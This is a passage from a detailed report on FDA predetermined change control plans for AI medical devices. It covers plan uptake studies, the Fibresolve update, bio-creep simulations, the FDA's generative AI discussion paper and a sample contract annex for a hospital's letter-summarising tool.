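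A maker that sells in several countries may therefore be free to release an update in one while it waits for permission in another. Hospitals in those countries could be using different versions of the same device, so a hospital that relies on a foreign study should check which version the researchers tested.

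## What the record of these plans shows

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. They took the list from the FDA's database in May 2025 and read the public summary of each decision by hand. Radiology devices had plans less often (15 of 125, or 12%) than devices from all other specialties combined (13 of 43, or 30%). US makers had plans for 17 of their 71 devices and foreign makers for 11 of their 97.

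Reading by hand led to some mistakes. The paper's own table describes Fibresolve, which analyses lung scans, as a tool for measuring liver fibrosis.

A newer count is much lower. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). A third study, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, used FDA databases up to April 2026 and found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

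These counts conflict. The 28 plans that Almarie and colleagues found for 2024 and the 22 radiology plans for 2025 add up to 50, seven more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The radiology study's figures also allow for at most 12 radiology plans before 2025, but Almarie and colleagues counted 15 in 2024 alone. The FDA's records may explain some of the disagreement. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's database disagreed with its published summary, and the researchers had to decide which was right. Still, by any of these counts, the great majority of AI devices have no plan.

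The radiology study also counted 170 devices with plans across all device types. Most of them probably contain no AI, since the law doesn't limit plans to AI devices.

### Why so few makers have a plan

Timing partly explains the low figure for 2024. The FDA published its final guidance that December, and the median device authorised that year had spent 162 days in review, so hardly any of these makers could have read the guidance before applying. The 22 radiology plans in 2025 suggest that the guidance helped. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* raises the possibility that other makers are waiting to see how the first plans turn out.

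AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes an industry request to exempt radiology software from premarket notification, the 510(k) review process. The FDA has since denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices, which, in the radiology study's interpretation, confirms that the agency prefers plans. A maker that expected an exemption may have seen little point in writing a plan.

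A plan may also save less time than it first appears to. The median 510(k) review in 2024 took 151 days. A maker that retrains its model every two years can probably accept a five-month wait, and might prefer waiting to drafting a plan and defending it to the FDA. A plan is much more useful to a maker that wants to release four updates a year.

Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. They conclude that some barriers remain unidentified. Almarie and colleagues suspect that makers are unsure how to manage a changing model under the FDA's new expectations, but they could not test this by reading summaries.

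### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and doctors who can't tell them apart from a CT scan may have to remove a piece of lung to examine. The FDA authorised the software in 2024, together with a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, describe an update made under that plan. They developed the software, and their affiliations include its maker, IMVARIA.

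Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 keeps that model and adds a second one, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two models' results, or uses version 1 alone if any of the extra information is missing. The developers trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, and the extra information was available for 63% of them.

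They tested both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation, none of whom were in the training data. The patients came from two US hospitals, and 83 had the disease. Specialists had settled each diagnosis through discussion and had surgical tissue to examine in 94.7% of cases.

The plan required version 2 to meet version 1's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears.) Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of ten percentage points.

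| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software flagged, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom the software cleared, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Flagged, among those with high-quality thin-slice scans, of 40 | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Cleared, among those with thin-slice scans, of 97 | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) |

Version 2 passed. On all 300 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and for specificity from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. Both lower bounds are well within the ten-point margin.

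It is less clear whether version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for the difference, but their test seems to have compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both, rather than how often each was right. They accept that the improvement is modest and not statistically significant. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions caught only 11.8% of cases.

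For a tool with a sensitivity of 41%, a ten-point margin could in principle let through a version that missed nearly a quarter of the patients version 1 had found. The fixed 30% target was stricter than it sounds. To show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity exceeds 30%, a version has to flag at least 33 of the 83 patients. Version 1 had flagged 34, so on this data a new version could flag at most one fewer and still meet the target.

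The main weakness is the reused test data, because the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients. The records also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test provides little evidence of whether the software has kept up with newer scanners or treatments. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the test was not an independent validation. It does show that a maker can carry out a plan roughly as the FDA intended, at least for one limited change.

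### How small losses add up

Fibresolve's maker did not have to choose between the previous version and the original, because they are the same when there has been only one update. The choice matters a great deal after several updates.

The same problem occurs in drug trials, where statisticians call it bio-creep. A trial may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, every drug can pass while the drugs slowly get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in AI devices in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the FDA first proposed change control plans. They think software is more exposed than drugs because makers can change it so quickly. Even a careful, honest maker might contribute to it by simplifying a model to make it cheaper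 or dropping an input that hospitals find tedious to enter.

If a maker tests each update against the previous version and allows a drop of one percentage point in sensitivity, ten updates can all pass while sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. If the maker instead tests every update against the original version, and the tests are exact, no update that passes can have a sensitivity below 89%.

Feng and colleagues simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. In most of them, a new version had to be no more than five points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and better on at least one of the two. The policies differed in which earlier versions they used for the comparison.

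In the first simulation, the maker kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In the second, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better, ten rounds at a time. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end of 50 runs.

| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
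|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation, and sensitivity and specificity both ended about seven points below the original's. Comparing each update with the original instead limited the loss to about one point. But this policy did badly in the second simulation, where it approved about 42 updates, both good and bad. Once the device had improved from 70% to 80%, a version that scored 75% still beat the original, so the policy approved it.

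Comparing each update with both the previous version and the original, as the FDA recommends, is better than making either comparison alone, but it still doesn't protect improvements made after authorisation. For example, alarm software might start with a sensitivity of 80% and reach 90% after some good updates. The maker might then release ten more, each of which cuts false alarms but lowers sensitivity by one point. Each update could pass against the previous version and be at least as sensitive as the original, but together they would take the hospital's device from 90% back to 80%.

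The policy that compared each new version with every approved version avoided both failures. It also used stricter tests to limit the expected number of bad approvals in any fifteen rounds to 0.2. It delayed good updates somewhat. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, sensitivity over the whole run averaged 75.3% under this policy and 77.1% under comparison with the latest version alone. That difference seems acceptable for a device whose failures could kill someone, though perhaps not for one that sorts appointment requests.

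Feng and colleagues' policies also test each proposed update on newly collected patient data, which Fibresolve's maker did not do. Reusing the same data becomes riskier with every update, because a maker that tried ten versions on the same 300 patients would probably find one that passed partly by luck.

The simulations mostly assume that the patients and the data stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that the better version at one time was the worse one later, even the strictest policy failed. The versions it approved averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the original without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a search for policies that still limit errors when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of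 years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### What the public record leaves out

Nobody outside the FDA and the companies knows how many of these plans have been used. All three counts are of authorised plans, and Almarie and colleagues say their data could not show updates made after authorisation. A maker that follows its plan doesn't submit a new application to the FDA, so researchers have no new decision to count. The Fibresolve update is public because its developers chose to write a paper about it. A company whose update had failed its tests would have less reason to publish, so published cases are a poor guide to how often updates succeed.

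According to Eglovitch, Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the summaries reported a list of planned changes, 83% a protocol for making them, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an assessment of their impact. But a summary can report a protocol without giving enough detail for a hospital to judge it. The radiology study graded the documentation from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. It found particularly little about how makers would monitor a device in use, or what fall in performance would make them retrain it. The researchers want the FDA to require standardised reporting of these points before it authorises a plan. Makers may well have given the agency more information than the summaries contain, but hospitals can't check whether they did.

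The plans are also weak on notifying users of updates. Among those that stated a notification method, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions for use. Only 33% mentioned a message in the software, and 30% mentioned direct correspondence with users. Just over half used more than one method. Where the labelling is the only notice, a hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could use a new version for months without knowing.

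The largest gap is in evidence about patients, because none of these studies compares the harm caused by devices with plans and devices without them. The closest is Li, He and colleagues' *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), which used a language model to read the FDA's summaries for 1,247 AI devices and 1,852 reports of injuries, malfunctions and other problems. The aim was to link what was known before authorisation, such as the type of validation study, with what went wrong afterwards. The same method could in principle test whether plans affect harm to patients.

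Comparing problem reports for devices with and without plans would be difficult. There are only about 1.5 reports per device, and most devices with plans are too new to have many. Makers often put problems in the wrong category, so the reports would need rechecking. Companies that write plans may be more careful, or update more often, than those that don't, and either habit could affect the results more than the plan itself. A model that misses slightly more cases after an update might never produce a report, because a doctor who relied on it may not learn of the mistake.

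Recalls are another possible measure, though they are rare. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI devices and found that those with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This finding is a reason to take gaps in public summaries seriously, but it doesn't show that a vague change control plan leads to worse updates.

There is often little evidence from before an update to compare the updated device with. Most AI devices cleared by the FDA have never been tested for their effect on patients' health (AuntMinnie, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). Makers usually test whether a device gives the right answer, as IMVARIA did, and a plan built on those tests can at best keep the device as accurate as it was.

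## Whether the plans can be carried over to models bought from an outside supplier

Predetermined change control plans depend on three conditions: the holder of the plan controls the change, the intended use is narrow enough to test, and a regulator can refuse the plan or punish a breach. Fibresolve met all three, since its maker had trained both versions of the model and answered to the FDA, and the model had one lung disease to recognise.

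The vendor of the letter summariser doesn't fully meet any of them. Its model belongs to another company, which can change or retire it. Doctors can disagree about whether a summary is good, whereas a patient either has the lung disease or doesn't. The FDA may also have no authority over the tool, because the agency regulates medical devices and, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), software for clinical documentation may not count as one.

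### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA describes these difficulties in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft or final guidance and sets no policy. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses.

Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA authorised its first change control plans years before it finalised its guidance on them, so it may again settle some questions by authorising individual devices before it writes rules.

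### Changes that the vendor does not make

A device that uses generative AI can change because its maker updates it, its model keeps evolving, or the developer of the underlying foundation model updates that model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA recognises all three. The agency is considering what each change should require, from an entry in the maker's own quality records to prior FDA authorisation. It names change control plans as one possible mechanism but accepts that makers may find it hard to specify changes to generative AI fully in advance.

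Many of the changes that the summariser's vendor makes itself would suit such a plan, because the vendor can keep the old setting if a test fails.

A change by the developer is harder to handle, mainly because the vendor cannot keep the old version indefinitely if the new one fails a test. Under a medical plan, the maker withholds a change that fails and keeps selling a version that has already passed. The vendor can do the same by pinning the model version, but only until the developer retires it. The vendor then has to move to another model or switch the product off. At that point, the test protects the hospital only if the hospital is prepared to do without the tool or the vendor has a second model ready.

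The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In October 2024 Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, asked the FDA whether one such control, a performance test repeated every night, would be enough to catch a cloud provider changing a model unexpectedly, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A nightly test is a good defence against an unannounced change, but it detects the change only after patients' letters have started going through the new model. A contract can require notice beforehand, though only of changes that the vendor knows about, so the hospital would want both.

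### Whether the use is narrow enough to test

The FDA would evaluate the finished device as the maker configures it, not the foundation model alone. This is right for a hospital, because a developer's scores on medical exam questions are weak evidence of how well a model summarises letters under a particular vendor's instructions. The agency is considering ten kinds of test, from which a maker would choose according to the device's use and risk. Some would suit the summariser well. The vendor might have to run the same letter repeatedly, reword it or reorder its contents, and check that instructions hidden in a document don't make the product act outside its purpose.

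The results would become a baseline, and the maker would test the device again on the same capabilities after a change to the model, instructions, retrieval or filters. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the FDA is considering repeat tests both on a fixed schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model.

A change control plan describes each change along with its test, so the FDA can judge whether the test suits the change. With repeat benchmarking, the maker can set the test before anyone knows what the change will be. That makes it usable for a new foundation model, but the choice of test cases matters much more. Suppose the old model always wrote in English, and its successor sometimes switches to Polish when a letter mentions that the patient speaks Polish. The new version will pass if the test set contains no such letter.

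A baseline fixed before the first sale also doesn't protect later improvements, a weakness that Feng and colleagues found in comparing updates only with the original.

The hospital would also have to decide what counts as a pass. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the FDA for discussing acceptance criteria without explaining how makers should derive them for a product whose outputs vary. She thinks this should have come before the discussion of risk and assessment methods. The FDA does suggest judging open-ended answers against a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. This would help with the summariser, but two doctors could still reasonably disagree about whether a summary is wrong if it leaves out a medicine that the ward stopped last week. The hospital would have to settle such points in a written marking guide before it set any threshold.

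A vendor can make the task easier to test by giving the model less to do. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. (MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may differ on what counts as such use, or UpDoc may have been cleared but not yet be on sale.) Similarly, the summariser's vendor could have an ordinary program copy the medicines from the hospital's prescribing record, so that the model writes only the account of the illness. A new model could still write a misleading account, but it could no longer drop a blood thinner from the medicines list.

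### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for falling performance. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those systems.

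Innolitics strongly supports relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale measures one model version on one group of patients, months before launch, and may cost more than a small company can raise. Monitoring can find failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but its argument is good for products built on another company's model. If the developer retires the tested version after 18 months, most of the evidence about that version no longer applies to the product.

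However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached patients, and it may miss a rare one. Suppose independent doctors reviewed 50 of the hospital's summaries a month, and one summary in 1,000 left out a blood thinner. They would have only about a 45% chance of seeing at least one such omission in a year. The trade therefore seems reasonable for faults that are common or that a program can look for, but much less reasonable for rare faults that only a careful reader would notice.

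Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has said, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, that data collected after sale could fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the ideas for control after sale may need new legal authority.

### Confidential files from model developers

If a developer's update makes a device unsafe, the FDA can act against the device maker, which must show that its product is safe and effective. The FDA has no comparable authority over a developer that only supplies the model. The discussion paper proposes reaching developers through a voluntary foundation model master file.

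The FDA already accepts master files for other products. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the idea to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may not want its customers to know how it makes them, but the FDA needs to know when it assesses a drug that uses the capsules. A master file lets the company tell the FDA directly.

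A model developer would similarly send the FDA a confidential file about its model. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, safeguards, and whether audit logs are available. It could also include commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also notes.

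This is a modest version of assessing the developer directly. One file could support many devices, and FDA reviewers would see facts that no hospital could get through a questionnaire. But the file would be out of date after an update unless the developer revised it, and the hospital could not read it. The commitment to give notice would probably be the most useful part for a buyer, but its value would depend on whom the developer promised to notify. A promise to notify the FDA would not obviously give the vendor, let alone the hospital, any right to hear of a change.

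Developers may also see little reason to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics suggests that a developer could attract device makers by disclosing. This seems plausible for a company that wants health care customers, but most of a large developer's revenue comes from outside health care. The FDA could create a stronger incentive by refusing devices whose suppliers made no commitments on updates, if it has the legal power to do so.

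### What the commenters wanted

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. The comments came from patients, health care providers and medical technology firms, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

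Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The American Hospital Association was among those that sent recommendations on the last day (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

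The American Hospital Association had set out its reasoning ten months earlier in *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which responded to a different FDA request. It wrote that vendors and developers "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It wanted standards that included performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation, and a duty to keep users informed about performance. It also pointed out that some rural and safety net hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI tools, which is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on buyers to test every update.

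Making "developers" responsible does not fully settle who is responsible when a product has two developers. The summariser's vendor can test the finished tool but can't see what changed in the model, and the model's developer knows what changed but not how the vendor uses the model. The FDA currently keeps the device maker responsible, which gives the maker a good reason to demand notice of model changes from its supplier but no means of getting it.

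Device makers want stable versions and long notice of changes, while model developers have to pay to keep old versions running. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has both among its members, along with hospitals. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber asks the FDA to judge how a device performs specific tasks under defined conditions, and to drop broad claims about "competency". It also wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because a sharp boundary would encourage makers to design around it. Applied to a supplier's update, the Chamber's approach would favour testing whether the device still does its listed tasks. That would keep testing affordable, but it would miss new behaviour outside those tasks.

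In 2025, CTA, which represents technology companies, praised the FDA for using change control plans for predictive AI. It urged the agency to study how generative AI differs before drafting new plan rules for it. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes with their model suppliers now rather than wait for rules.

Patients' organisations have put more emphasis on results. The National Health Council, whose members include many of the leading US patient groups, told the FDA in 2025 that regulation should prioritise patient safety, consistent performance and public trust. Of these, an unannounced model change most directly threatens consistent performance. Two patients with nearly identical letters could get different summaries because one left hospital before the change and the other after it. The American Medical Association has also called for risk-based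 oversight, in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*.

### The European rule on planned changes

Article 43 of the EU AI Act exempts planned changes from a new conformity assessment, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market) must also have described the change in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The change then doesn't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

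When a developer replaces one foundation model with another, the change doesn't easily fit this description, because the system has not learned anything in use. The Act's general definition may help the vendor more, because it defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider could therefore try to include a future model change in its first assessment. But an assessor might not accept "we will move to the developer's next model" as a planned change, since the provider could say so little about what would be different.

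High-risk systems include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that need certification by an outside body. A tool that only summarises letters may be in neither group. For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes first. The European rule is weaker than an FDA plan in that respect.

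Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A vendor that builds a high-risk system on a bought model therefore has a legal basis for asking the model's developer about updates, though the Act doesn't specify a notice period.

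The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no experience of how assessors will treat planned changes. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### A sample change plan for the letter summariser

The hospital can still put much of a medical change control plan into its contract with the vendor. Hall Render advises companies that depend on outside models to review their terms on versions, audit rights, update notices, incidents and contingency plans. The sample annex below turns those headings into specific terms, with illustrative wording and numbers.

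| Subject | What the vendor agrees to | Can the hospital enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted version | Record the model's snapshot name, the fallback model, the instructions, the filters and the reference lists | Yes, if the developer offers snapshot names |
| Small changes | Correct drug and abbreviation lists or fix errors in the instructions, after an automatic check on 100 high-risk letters | Yes |
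| Larger changes | Change the model version, length limit, filters or fallback model only after the full tests below | Yes for the vendor's own changes; for the model, only until the developer retires the old version |
| Changes outside the plan | Seek a new assessment before using another developer's model as the main one, adding a function, widening access to records, or letting the product learn from use | Yes |
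| Quality test | Run 600 fixed letters, which the hospital's doctors mark against an agreed guide. The acceptance rate must not be more than 3 points below that of any version accepted earlier, allowing for chance | Yes |
| Serious omissions | Run 4,750 past letters, with at most one confirmed omission of a high-risk medicine or an allergy | Yes |
| Notice | Give 30 days' notice of its own larger changes, pass on the developer's notices within 3 days, and report emergency changes the same day | Yes, but only for changes the vendor knows about |
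| Rollback | Restore the previous version within one working day if the hospital asks, for at least 14 days after a switch | Only while the developer still serves that version |
| Fallback | Keep a second model, from a different developer, that has passed the same tests. If neither model is acceptable, switch the tool off and charge nothing while it is off | Yes |
| Evidence | Log which model wrote each summary, keep the test results, and allow the hospital to run its own weekly test | Yes, though the hospital relies on the developer to report the model's name correctly |

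The quality test works like the FDA's intensive care example, but with the same letters for both versions. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the new version's acceptance rate minus the earlier version's, and $d$ the share of letters on which the doctors' verdict changed. With $n$ letters, the new version passes if

$$\hat{\Delta} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\hat{\Delta}^2}{n}} > -0.03.$$

Suppose the verdict changes on 30 of the 600 letters. The new version passes if it spoils 18 summaries and repairs 12, because the measured loss is one point and the pessimistic estimate is 2.8 points. It fails if it spoils 19 and repairs 11, because the pessimistic estimate rises to 3.1 points. A new version that is truly as good as the old one would have about a 91% chance of passing with 600 letters but only about an 80% chance with 430, which would give the vendor a fair complaint about the test. At three minutes each,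 600 summaries take 30 hours of doctors' time. Comparing the new version with every accepted version follows the safest of the policies that Feng and colleagues simulated.

The test for serious omissions allows one failure because allowing none would reject too many good products. A product that leaves out a high-risk medicine once in 10,000 letters would pass this test about 92% of the time, compared with 74% if no failures were allowed in 3,000 letters. Both rules give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If a program did the first check and sent 2% of the summaries to a doctor, the doctor would need about five hours to check them.

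The schedule is tight when the developer gives only 60 days' notice of a retirement. The vendor would tell the hospital by day 3 and deliver a version adapted to the new model by day 25. The doctors would finish marking by day 45, and the vendor would switch the next day, leaving 14 days in which the hospital could still go back to the old model. If the new version failed, the vendor would have about two weeks to fix and retest it, which is probably enough for one attempt. After that, the vendor would have to use the fallback model.

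A small hospital without the staff for this could rely on a test shared among the vendor's customers and mark only a few dozen of its own letters.

The annex lets the hospital refuse a change, stop paying or end the contract, and the logs give it some evidence of a breach. The hospital's remedies are still much weaker than the FDA's. Vendors commonly cap their liability at a year's fees, and a hospital that depends on the summariser may be reluctant to leave.

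Neither party can make the developer keep a model running, give longer notice or leave its safety classifiers unchanged. The vendor can promise only to pass on what the developer tells it and to have another model ready. If the developer tightened a classifier overnight, the weekly test might detect the change, but only after some letters had gone to a weaker model.

The annex deals with only one of the three risks, behaviour drift, and it can miss drift that is small or rare. It does not test for emergent capabilities, the abilities that the hospital did not ask for, although the clause on wider access may limit the damage they cause. It also does not prevent misuse. The main contract's security terms can cover misuse of the summariser itself, but no contract with the vendor binds strangers who use the same model.
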